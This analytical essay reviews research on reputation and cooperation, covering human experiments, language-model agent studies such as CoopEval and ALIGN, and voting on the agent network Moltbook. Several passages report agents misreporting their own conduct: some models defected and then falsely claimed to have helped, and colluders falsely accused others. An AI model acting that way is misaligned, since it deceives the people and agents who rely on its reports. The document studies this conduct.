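Panchanathan and Boyd's condition doesn't include the group's benefit from the collective good. Members contribute because contributing secures them help, so the model works equally well if the contribution is useless. It can even sustain a custom that takes more from each member than it gives the group. Van Vugt and Hardy found something similar in people, who gave in public to goods that were already secure or already lost. Agents rewarded for each entry would have as much reason to post a worthless one as a useful one, unless the record showed which entries were useful.

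The link between reputation and contribution is harder to establish than to maintain. Shunners can't survive among defectors if there are too few shunners to help one another. Panchanathan and Boyd show that a modest tendency for similar agents to end up in the same groups can solve this, especially when mutual aid lasts a long time.

A few Shunners don't solve the problem in a population whose members already help one another but ignore the collective good. The Shunners refuse to help non-contributors, who consider one another in good standing and so stop helping the Shunners. In this case, a longer period of mutual aid makes things worse for the Shunners, because they are excluded from more of it.

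Once Shunners are common enough, they take over. That threshold is less than half the population if the collective good is worth more than what contributors give up to produce it and defectors can't spread among Shunners. Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that chance, or competition between groups, could bring a population past the threshold. On a platform for AI agents, a designer might bring it past by showing each agent's contributions beside its requests for help. The other agents would still decide whether to help, but they would all have the same information and an obvious way to use it.

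### The same link among people

Panchanathan and Boyd could cite laboratory evidence that the threat of losing help sustains contributions. In an experiment at the University of Hamburg, 114 first-year students played in groups of six under made-up names. In the public goods rounds, each student could put 2.50 German marks into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the six. A contributor got back about 0.83 marks from their own contribution, so contributing cost about 1.67 marks. In the helping rounds, a donor could pay 2.50 marks to give another student 4 marks, after seeing how that student had behaved in both kinds of round.

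Ten groups alternated between the two games for 16 rounds. The other nine played eight public goods rounds followed by eight helping rounds. Contributions fell in those nine groups, as they usually do in public goods games, but held up in the alternating groups. Students in the alternating groups who had just refused to contribute were more likely to be refused help in the next round. The alternating groups also earned more from the public good.

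All the groups then played four more public goods rounds. The experimenters told about half of them that no more helping rounds would follow. Contributions declined in those groups and held steady in the others. Everyone could still see who contributed, so visibility alone had not kept people giving. The students behaved much as a calculating agent would, at least once they knew they had no more help to lose.

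The help did not always cover the cost of contributing. In a related experiment, 72 students could give money to one another and to UNICEF. The experimenters secretly told one player in each group either always or never to give to UNICEF. The players who always gave received more from the rest of their group, but only about 0.33 marks for every mark they donated. UNICEF was not a good the group shared, and contributions to one that was might have earned more. But giving still left these players poorer, so an agent that considered only its own payoff would have stopped.

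### Other benefits of a good reputation

A good record could bring benefits other than personal help. In *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,500 agents on a grid, each playing public goods games with its four neighbours. Contributing raised an agent's reputation and free riding lowered it, but its reputation also depended on those of its neighbours. Agents could be more likely to copy neighbours with good reputations, and a group could get more out of the same contributions if the agent at its centre had a good reputation.

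When the pool was only doubled and these advantages were small, contributions died out, even though the simulation still tracked everyone's reputation. When both advantages were large, contributors formed clusters that did well, and other agents copied them.

That fits the donation game, where a record brings no benefit unless others act on it. But He and colleagues simply assume that reputable groups are more productive. The extra output also goes to every member, including free riders, so it gives an agent less reason to contribute than help that others can withhold from free riders would.

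### Help in place of esteem

In the linked games, the prospect of future help gives agents a reason to contribute, as the wish for respect does in Willer's account. An agent only needs to have tasks that other agents can make easier, and to expect enough of their help to make up for what it loses by contributing.

Esteem, such as a moral rating or a barnstar, takes nothing from the giver, while a donor loses c each time they help. Members still gain from exchanging help, whether or not the collective good exists, because the recipient gains more than the donor loses. But each time the group excludes a free rider, it gives up the gains from helping that member, and Panchanathan and Boyd note that this leaves the group worse off on average.

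Contributions made in return for help also depend more on circumstances than those made out of concern for the group. An agent that contributes only to get help later will stop when it no longer needs help, learns that the game is about to end, or finds an easier way to stay in good standing.

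## Reputation experiments with language-model agents

An agent that cares only about its own payoff has a reason to earn a good reputation if other agents reward it. Two papers at the same 2026 machine-learning conference tested whether language-model agents do this. When Tewolde and colleagues showed agents a record of one another's conduct, the agents achieved about a third of the possible gains from cooperation. When Zhu and colleagues let agents gossip instead, several models cooperated almost every time.

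Both teams told the agents to maximise their own payoffs. That instruction stands in for people's desire for status in a group, so neither paper can show whether agents would care about their reputations without being given this goal. The experiments test whether agents help those with good records and whether the prospect of such help makes them cooperate.

### Earlier experiments

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had language models play the donation game with copies of themselves. According to Zhu and colleagues, cooperation could emerge through cultural evolution, in which successful strategies spread, but only from favourable starting conditions. The game had a known end, so strictly self-interested agents should never have donated. Any cooperation must have come from something other than correct reasoning about payoffs, perhaps habits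 the models picked up from human text.

In *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (2025), Ren, Fu and colleagues gave agents explicit reputation scores, which the agents updated after interacting or hearing gossip and used to decide whom to stay connected to. Zhu and colleagues object that some of the agents were altruists from the start. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a reputation system can get started when nobody cooperates yet, which is when starting one is hardest.

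### A record of past moves

CoopEval, a set of tests by Tewolde and colleagues, used six agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with extended reasoning and one without.

The agents played four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2. The public goods game has three players and a multiplier of 1.5. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose prices, and each does best by slightly undercutting the other.

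In the reputation condition, agents met new partners every round and saw what those partners had done in the past three rounds. A deeper version also showed how the partners' own partners had behaved. The game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round.

Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with three alternatives: repetition, mediation and contracts. Repetition kept agents with the same partners, so they could reciprocate directly. Mediation let an agent delegate its decision to a mediator, which might cooperate only if everyone else had delegated too. Contracts let agents agree to pay one another based on what each of them did. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

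The table shows the results on a scale from 0, where everyone defects (refuses to cooperate), to 1, where everyone cooperates. The scores for individual games are average payoffs converted to that scale.

| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Traveller's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Reputation, deeper history | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
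| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Without a mechanism, every model in CoopEval except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found free riding mainly in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but in CoopEval, Qwen3-30B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini defected as well. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all kinds of models on text from reasoning models.

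Reputation helped a good deal in the trust game, somewhat in the prisoner's dilemma and not at all in the traveller's dilemma. Giving agents the deeper history lowered the average score. In theory, agents need that history to apply rules such as Stern Judging, but these agents may not have been able to use it well.

The low scores don't mean that cooperation was a bad bet. In the public goods game, a free rider saves 0.5 points. Suppose the other players respond by contributing nothing to that player's groups for the three rounds in which the record shows the offence. The free rider then loses 0.5 in each of those rounds, and after allowing for the chance that the game ends first, the expected loss is

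0.5 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) ≈ 0.98

That is almost twice what the free rider saved. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms they tested can sustain full cooperation if the future matters enough, and that their settings comfortably meet this condition. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, and reputation did little to move the agents away from it.

Tewolde and colleagues included a fifth game, the stag hunt, as a check. In this game, an agent does best by cooperating if it expects its partner to cooperate, so it has no temptation to free ride. The average payoff was 3.67 out of 5 without a mechanism and 4.96 with the simpler record, and no other mechanism did better. A record therefore seems to work much better when agents only need reassurance about one another than when they can gain by letting others down.

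### Reputation in the public goods game

CoopEval's public goods game is the only test of a collective good in either paper. Each contribution raises the group's total payoff by the same amount, so the score in the table is also the share of possible contributions that agents made, weighted toward early rounds. Agents made about 3% of possible contributions without a mechanism, 17% with the simpler record and 10% with the deeper one.

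In the first round, when nobody had a history, every model except the two versions of Gemini free-rode at least half the time. Contributing early doesn't seem to have helped Gemini. With the deeper history, its reasoning version earned an average of 0.95 points a round, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. A player in this game averages less than 1 only if it contributes more often than its two partners combined.

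Agents also had no good way to punish a free rider, since withholding a contribution hurts a reliable partner just as much. If one in six agents in a large population is a free rider, a cooperative agent will encounter at least one in about 17% of its pairs but about 31% of its groups of three. Agents that refuse to contribute alongside any free rider will therefore often withhold contributions from one another.

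Contracts don't have this problem. Suppose a contract requires the other two players to give each contributor 0.5 points apiece. Contributing normally leaves a player 0.5 points worse off, so under this contract it leaves them 0.5 points better off. If all three contribute, the transfers cancel out and each player has 1.5 points. In this game, 94% of the contracts agents proposed made contributing at least as good for a player as free riding, whatever the other players did.

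Agents made 88% of possible contributions with contracts and 17% with reputation. Much of that advantage comes from external enforcement. The agents choose the terms, but the experimenters' software enforces them on everyone who signs. Mediation also relies on an outside party to follow its announced plan. Contracts divided the gains unevenly. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points and Qwen3-30B 1.78, although both scores varied greatly between runs.

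Repetition, which needs no outside enforcer, improved its score across all four games from 0.59 to 0.99 when Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earned more. They couldn't run the same simulation for reputation, because its agents play in a changing population rather than in fixed match-ups. Competition between models might also make reputation more effective, but CoopEval provides no evidence on this.

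### Past cooperators and strangers

In the reputation results, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, so a bad record made an agent less likely to receive help. But agents also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history yet, which seems to contradict indirect reciprocity.

The comparison may understate the effect of good records, because agents lacked a history only in the first round. If cooperation declined over time for some other reason, partners with good records would have received less of it because they appeared later. A partner that cooperated in the last round may also have defected in one of the two rounds before it. But if agents were eager to reward good conduct, a good record should have done more to offset these disadvantages.

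Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the agents' stated reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. In the reputation condition, agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of decisions. They occasionally mentioned reciprocity when they kept the same partners, but not when they met new ones. They hardly ever expressed concern for social norms in any condition.

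These reasons look nothing like the respect for contributors that Willer found in people. Tewolde and colleagues had told the models to maximise their own points, so the models might show such respect under different instructions. But an operator that gives a commercial agent similar instructions should not expect it to reward contributors because it thinks they deserve it.

### Gossip instead of a record

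In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, which use a system they call ALIGN, a donor decides whether to help a recipient. The recipient then writes a short public message about the decision in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Writing a message doesn't reduce the recipient's payoff. All the agents can read every message, but they don't see a record of everyone's conduct.

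The main test is a donation game with nine agents, in which helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 5. It runs for 36 rounds, so every pair meets once and each agent decides four times whether to help. In the open-ended version, the instructions describe the game as endless and give a discount factor of 0.99.

The table shows the percentage of decisions in which donors helped. The last two columns come from tests in which recipients could send only a 0 or a 1. The game was open-ended except where the heading mentions a known end.

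| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0 | 94 | 0 | 87 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 26 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 10 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0 | 100 | 0 | 82 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 20 | 99 |
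| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 3 | 56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 19 | 36 |

Zhu and colleagues classify the first four as chat models and the last four as reasoning models. The reasoning models never helped without gossip, but helped between 69% and 100% of the time with it. These are averages of only five runs per model, and some models' results varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 24 percentage points for Qwen3-235B.

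The models' explanations suggest why they behaved differently. In its thinking mode, DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoned that refusing would save 1 point now but could lose it 5 points each time it was a recipient later. In the same game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite overlooked the gossip and decided that nobody could reward or punish it in future.

Gossip also helped in other games between pairs of agents, though less consistently. In an open-ended prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, cooperation among the reasoning models rose from zero to between 49% and 100%. In an investment game, DeepSeek's thinking mode went from investing nothing to investing 70% of its money, while Kimi K2 invested nothing either way. In a simulated market where buyers could post reviews, sellers running on Kimi K2 supplied high-quality goods 99% of the time, up from 26% without reviews.

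### What the agents get from praise

In the games with a known end, recipients can still praise donors, but a self-interested agent can no longer expect praise to bring it help. These games therefore test whether praise appeals to agents in itself. In the donation game, the reasoning models helped at most 2% of the time, unlike the people who kept giving in the final round of Simpson and colleagues' experiment.

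The instructions partly explain this, because they defined each agent's goal as its own expected payoff. An agent that gave up points for praise would have been disobeying them. The reasoning models followed the instructions closely and treated a good reputation only as a means of getting help.

GPT-4o Mini behaved more like a person who cares about being judged. In the prisoner's dilemma with a known end, its cooperation rose from 23% without gossip to 84% with it, although cooperating still could not increase its payoff. The newer reasoning models showed much less of this unrewarded cooperation. GPT-4o Mini may have misunderstood the incentives or imitated how people behave when others are talking about them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation in their experiments may depend partly on human assumptions about reputation that models learned in training.

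The tests with signals suggest that the strongest models can cooperate without the emotional content of gossip. When Zhu and colleagues replaced messages with a 0 or a 1 and didn't say what the numbers meant, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. In one run, its written explanation was that nobody could be sure how others would interpret the signal. When all the agents shared a definition of 1 as positive and 0 as negative, o4-mini's cooperation returned to 99%.

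Zhu and colleagues conclude that signals can't fully replace language, because four of the eight models cooperated less with explained signals than with gossip. Qwen3-235B's cooperation, for example, fell from 69% to 36%. But with five runs per condition, none of the four differences is much larger than its standard error, so they could be due to chance. The experiment establishes that agents need a shared understanding of a judgement, but it is much less clear that they need the judgement in words.

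### Defectors, colluders and liars

A reputation system also has to cope with agents that try to exploit it. Zhu and colleagues first added an agent that always defected and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as more of them met it and warned the rest. This result is encouraging, but an agent that always defects is the easiest kind of free rider to identify.

A harder test involved two colluders, which always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. The ordinary agents compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted accusations that didn't fit. But false accusations could still have left them worse off than before the colluders arrived, and a larger group of colluders could produce more false praise.

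Ordinary agents sometimes lied or made mistakes even without attackers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had just defected, and Qwen3-235B condemned a donor that had helped. Cooperation survived this level of error in the main tests.

Cooperation was more fragile when donors could also publish reports about themselves. DeepSeek's thinking mode still helped every time and always reported truthfully, and o4-mini was nearly as reliable. But cooperation fell from 94% to 15% for Llama 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% for Kimi K2 and from 69% to zero for Qwen3-235B. These three models often defected and then claimed to have helped. In one case, Qwen3-235B expected the recipient to expose the lie but reasoned that other agents might not know whom to believe.

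Zhu and colleagues describe the system as robust to such reports because most models still cooperated. The three failures seem at least as important for a shared deployment, because platforms commonly let agents describe their own work and their operators can't assume that every agent will run on one of the more honest models.

### Why the results differ

The two papers' results differ partly because they used different games. Both included a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, in which agents cooperated about 41% of the time with Tewolde and colleagues' simpler record. With gossip, Zhu and colleagues' eight models averaged about 65%, ranging from 17% to 100%. The difference in this game is real but much smaller than the headline results suggest. CoopEval's overall score is so low largely because it includes the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, which Zhu and colleagues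 did not test.

The value that agents place on the future is unlikely to be the main cause of the rest of the difference. ALIGN's discount factor of 0.99 makes a reputation more valuable than CoopEval's 80% chance of another round, but each paper has evidence against this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues lowered ALIGN's discount factor to 0.5, o4-mini still helped 97% of the time and DeepSeek's thinking mode 80%. Both models stopped helping almost completely only at 0.1, which is below the threshold at which helping is in an agent's interest. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, raising the chance of another round didn't increase cooperation. With the simpler record, cooperation fell from 54% at a 70% chance to 41% at 80% and 32% at 90%, the reverse of what theory predicts. Neither paper ran the other's models, so discounting may still play some part.

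Zhu and colleagues also set a higher benefit for helping. Their recipients gained five times what donors gave up, compared with twice what the cooperating player gave up in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. To sustain cooperation, self-interested agents need a discount factor of at least 0.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Both experiments exceed these thresholds, but a larger margin might matter to agents that are unsure what others will do. This is conjecture, because neither team varied the benefit while keeping everything else the same.

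The mix of models may matter more. ALIGN's main results compare groups in which all agents run on the same model, so an agent's partners tend to reason as it does. If one copy of o4-mini concludes that helping will benefit it, the others probably will too. CoopEval's agents faced several different models, including GPT-4o, which sometimes chose at random to stay unpredictable. Random choices make a record harder to interpret, and a few defectors can discourage the other agents from cooperating. Results under repetition improved once better-performing models took over, which fits this explanation, but a direct test would require using ALIGN's gossip in mixed groups.

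CoopEval agents also had to decide for themselves what a list of moves with neutral labels, such as A0 and A1, revealed about a partner, whereas ALIGN agents read another agent's verdict. A 0 or a 1 with an agreed meaning was enough for the strongest ALIGN models, so the advantage may come from a shared standard of good conduct, whether or not agents express it in words. CoopEval's results fit this explanation, because agents did worse with the deeper history. Tewolde and colleagues did not test a record that labels each agent as good or bad, but they suggest it as future work.

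A related experiment supports the idea that the form of the information matters. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports Gallego's finding that agents cooperated more when they received four measures of social outcomes as well as their own reward. Gallego also identified ways for agents to exploit the definitions of these measures without making the group better off.

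ALIGN's agents also had two aids to their reasoning, an explanation of how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium and notes they kept on past decisions. Removing the explanation made little difference overall. Without the notes, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B stopped helping altogether, while the other six models helped at least 97% of the time. The strongest models' success therefore didn't depend on the notes, though the weaker reasoning models may have needed them to cooperate at all.

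### Newer models and collective goods

The two papers have no model in common, and they classify reasoning models differently. Zhu and colleagues count Qwen3-235B-Instruct as a reasoning model, while Tewolde and colleagues count the smaller Qwen3-30B-Instruct as non-reasoning. Comparing individual models is therefore safer than claiming that reasoning in general makes agents more or less cooperative.

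The models in both papers date from 2024 or 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently. Research on the question has continued. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, from October 2026, compares reasoning with non-reasoning models. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, from July, moves the comparison of mechanisms to a simulated market with several goods and adds attackers that also run on language models.

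More capable models may well be better at recognizing when a good reputation will benefit them. If they follow the pattern of o4-mini and DeepSeek's thinking mode, they will cooperate reliably under good conditions and hardly at all when they know the game is about to end or nobody is reporting their behavior. But CoopEval's newer models did not always benefit more from a reputation system than its older ones. In the public goods game with the simpler record, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B earned more than GPT-5.2, Claude or either version of Gemini. Those earnings don't show which models contributed most, because a player can earn more by free riding.

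The evidence that reputation sustains collective goods is much weaker than the evidence that it sustains help between two agents. ALIGN's successes all come from games in which an agent deals with one partner at a time and can refuse that partner without hurting anyone else. In the one game where agents produced something for a whole group, reputation raised contributions only from about 3% to 17%.

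Neither paper tests the arrangement Panchanathan and Boyd proposed, in which free riders on a collective good lose help they need elsewhere. The experiments suggest that this arrangement could work better than reputation in a public goods game alone. Agents in both papers readily refused known defectors, and this arrangement would let them do so without withdrawing their contributions from everyone else. They would still have to treat a failure to contribute as a reason to refuse help, and the tests with unexplained signals suggest that they may not do this unless they all understand the rule.

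## Who does the judging: votes, praise and paid rewards among agents

In the experiments described so far, agents did not have to volunteer their judgements. Tewolde and colleagues' software listed every agent's recent moves, and Zhu and colleagues asked each recipient for a message about its donor. On an open platform, agents have to decide whether to judge one another. Judging well takes effort but benefits the whole group, so each agent has a reason to leave it to others.

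### Why status might not need paid judges

Paying the judges would not end this second-order free riding, because somebody would have to provide the payments, which creates a third-order problem, then a fourth, and so on. Willer argues that status avoids this regress because people don't decide whether to grant it. When Ann learns that Bob has been generous, she automatically thinks better of him, and her good opinion is the reward he wants.

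Ann might still hide her opinion because she and Bob compete for rank. Willer argues that people who refuse to give credit look selfish and lose standing themselves, citing research among the Shuar of South America, where people who showed more respect for altruists tended to have higher status. This is only a correlation, and high-status people may find it easier to praise others. The judgement then has to spread, and people readily spread it by gossiping.

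An AI agent may well form a good opinion of Bob after reading about his generosity, and will probably describe him more favourably, because a language model's output depends on the text it has just read. But the opinion disappears at the end of the session unless the agent saves it, and it doesn't benefit Bob until the agent votes for him, writes about him or helps him. People show respect partly without meaning to, in how they listen and whose advice they take, but an agent has to choose to vote, write or help. Fear of seeming a bad sport won't prompt it to do so unless it cares about its own standing.

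### Paying to reward others

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used their public goods game, played by seven copies of a model, to test whether agents would judge one another at their own expense. At the start of each of the 15 rounds, every agent joined one of two institutions. Each institution had its own pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6, but only one allowed members to reward or fine one another after contributing.

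Each agent had 20 tokens it could contribute and another 20 it could keep. Agents that had joined the institution that allowed rewards and fines could also spend the second 20 on those. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a fine took three from the agent being fined. The agents couldn't talk to one another and their names changed every round, so an agent that gave a reward couldn't expect the recipient to return the favour and had little selfish reason to give one.

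The table compares the models with people in the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that inspired the design. Free riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the institution with rewards and fines | Fines per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
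| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found four patterns of contribution over time. The four models without extended reasoning (Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and the two versions of GPT-4o) reached high contributions and kept them up. Contributions from o1-mini fell to nothing. On its low and medium settings, o3-mini gave much the same amount every round, whatever the others did. On its high setting, o3-mini swung between cooperating and defecting, as did o1-preview.

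All the models rewarded more often than they fined, while people did the opposite. The cooperative models also gave reasons that resemble the ones Willer attributes to people. Of their explanations for rewards and fines, 85% mentioned encouraging cooperation, 35% mentioned fairness or ethics, and only 2.5% mentioned the agent's own reputation. The agents that Tewolde and colleagues tested hardly ever mentioned social norms, but they had been told to maximise their own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal. Agents may therefore be willing to reward merit unless an operator gives them a goal that discourages it.

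It is less clear whether the rewards sustained the contributions, because these models might have contributed anyway. Every group had the option of rewards and fines, so there was no group without that option to compare them with. GPT-4o mini chose the institution without rewards about two times in five and still never free-rode. In a single further run, Llama contributed just as much when a fine took away one token instead of three.

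Judging can also leave a group worse off. If nobody contributes or fines, each agent ends the round with 40 tokens. Contributions can only increase the group's total, and rewards move tokens from one agent to another. Yet o3-mini on its high setting averaged 36.95 tokens, so its fines must have destroyed more than its contributions added. That figure comes from one run, but it is a reason not to assume that active judges make a group better off.

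Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested these models between January and March 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them. The judging was also only partly voluntary. In every round, the program prompted each member of the institution with rewards to decide how many tokens to give and to whom. The agents could answer zero, but they could not overlook the choice the way an agent on a public platform can.

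### Votes on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. It opened on 28 January 2026, and Meta later acquired it. As on Reddit, agents post in topic-based communities, comment on posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. An agent's profile shows its karma, a running score meant to reflect how others have received its contributions. Humans are only supposed to watch.

Agents typically join Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. At regular intervals, the agent downloads a checklist from the site and follows its steps, which are to look at the feed and perhaps comment or post. A separate reference file describes what else agents can do and advises them, among other things, to upvote good posts. For roughly the first month, the checklist had no voting step. Nobody paid the agents to take part.

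*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from about the first 40 days. No upvotes were given to 97.3% of the comments or 53.9% of the posts. The posts received 19,340 downvotes, about 0.6% of the number of upvotes, whereas downvotes usually make up 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit. The comments received 1,084 downvotes in total.

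Many comments on human sites also go unnoticed, and the study gives no comparable figure for them. But agents on Moltbook had the attention and opportunity to judge what they were answering, and they seldom recorded a judgement. Half of all first comments arrived within a minute of the post. One post had 99,463 comments by Moltbook's own count, but only two upvotes.

The votes they did cast seem to have carried little information. The number of upvotes on a post was almost unrelated to its length (a correlation of 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) or to whether it contained a link (0.02). Length and links are crude measures of quality, though, and a few posts with thousands of votes can dominate a correlation. But 85% of posts with 500 words or more drew some response, compared with 17% of posts with ten words or fewer.

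The votes show no sign that agents penalised accounts for posting harmful content. Zerhoudi and colleagues used software to classify about 2.5 million posts and comments, starting from posts that people had labelled by hand. They picked out the ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content. Those ten had 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, or 368 upvotes for every downvote. The average account in the classified data had about 190 upvotes for every downvote.

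Karma was an equally poor guide to who had contributed. The account with the most karma had about 235,000 points but only four posts. No post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so upvotes on four posts could not account for that total. Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that the leading accounts did not get their karma by taking part. Across all accounts, the correlation between karma and activity was only 0.05, though a score that rewarded quality over quantity might also correlate weakly with activity.

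Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, take the more favourable view that agents prefer to follow others with a proven record. They base this on a sample of 3,050 posts, in which the correlation with followers was 0.43 for karma and 0.25 for an author's number of posts. But an account that appears often in the feed would gain both votes and followers even if nobody had judged its record. In the much larger Passau data, the correlation between karma and followers was 0.001.

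### What changed when the instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to Moltbook's instruction files from archived copies, which let them compare behavior before and after each change.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, with a pause between comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents to check in every 30 minutes, not every four hours | Posts receiving a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
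| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following others | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New checklist | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

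Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints change agents' conduct immediately, while agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. The limits on new agents are the best evidence for the first claim. They allowed three posts and 20 comments on the first day, and activity dropped by 88%. The limits seem not to have held completely, because new agents still averaged 3.57 posts.

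The second claim rests largely on the March redesign. Moltbook cut the checklist from eight steps to four and made replying to comments on one's own posts the first priority. It also added an instruction to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy". The share of comments with an upvote then rose by less than half a percentage point, from 4.4% to 4.8%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues describe as a 10.7% increase. The share of posts with an upvote fell slightly, from 62.5% to 60.9%.

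The new first priority made no visible difference either. Authors took part in 13.1% of the discussions under their posts before the redesign and 12.7% after it. The study had only four days of data after the redesign, so both steps may have had more effect later. The evidence so far shows that agents didn't vote much without a step for voting, but it doesn't show that adding one solves the problem.

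Agents had not completely ignored the advice either. The posts in the data had 3.2 million upvotes, though hardly anyone voted on comments, and most of the 40 days came before the redesign.

The line between constraints and advice is also less clear than the conclusion suggests. The cryptocurrency ban was a sentence in the reference file. The March checklist told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and Zerhoudi and colleagues credit that sentence with halving the number of posts. Agents apparently followed both instructions without software enforcing them. But both asked agents to do less, and it may be easier to stop an agent from doing something than to get it to start doing something new, such as judging others.

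That is only a guess, because the study had no group of agents that kept the old instructions. Some changes came close together, and Moltbook's total activity was rising and falling for other reasons. For example, cryptocurrency posts fell by 83% after the ban, but their share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts declined too.

If the checklist turns out to be what gets agents to vote, the judging will depend on whoever writes it. Moltbook would not be an external enforcer in the usual sense, since it would hand out no rewards or penalties itself. But members of Willer's groups form opinions of one another without any reminder.

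### Whose votes were they?

Some of the activity on Moltbook did not come from agents acting on their own. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how much from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its checklist on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent at odd moments will make the intervals uneven. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts over 14 days, about 15% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 55% were irregular enough to suggest human influence, and the remaining 30% were unclear.

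Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach, which made it possible to test the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so accounts run by attentive humans should have come back first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 88% had irregular timing.

Irregular timing may not always indicate a human. Zerhoudi and colleagues applied a similar measure to the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March and found that 99 were irregular. Many of their actions came less than a second apart, too fast for a person, so Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret the irregularity as a sign of scripts that work in bursts. Some of Li's 55% may be scripts too. Whether humans or scripts run them, these accounts provide little evidence of how an agent behaves when it reads a post and decides for itself what to do.

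Automated spam makes the totals harder to interpret. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments before Moltbook intervened, after which their share fell to 0.5%. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly every owner had just one agent, but they counted only agents whose profiles linked to an owner's X account, so the two findings may describe different groups.

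These problems are worse for votes than for posts, because a post has an author, but Moltbook publishes only the number of votes and not who cast them (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026). *Let There Be Claws*, the paper that notes this, found that 1% of accounts received 97% of all upvotes in its data from the first 12 days. One post had 886,840 upvotes, over a hundred times the highest count in the Passau data, which cover the same period. Neither study explains the difference. It could come from votes that Moltbook later deleted, which might also explain the account with four posts and 235,000 karma.

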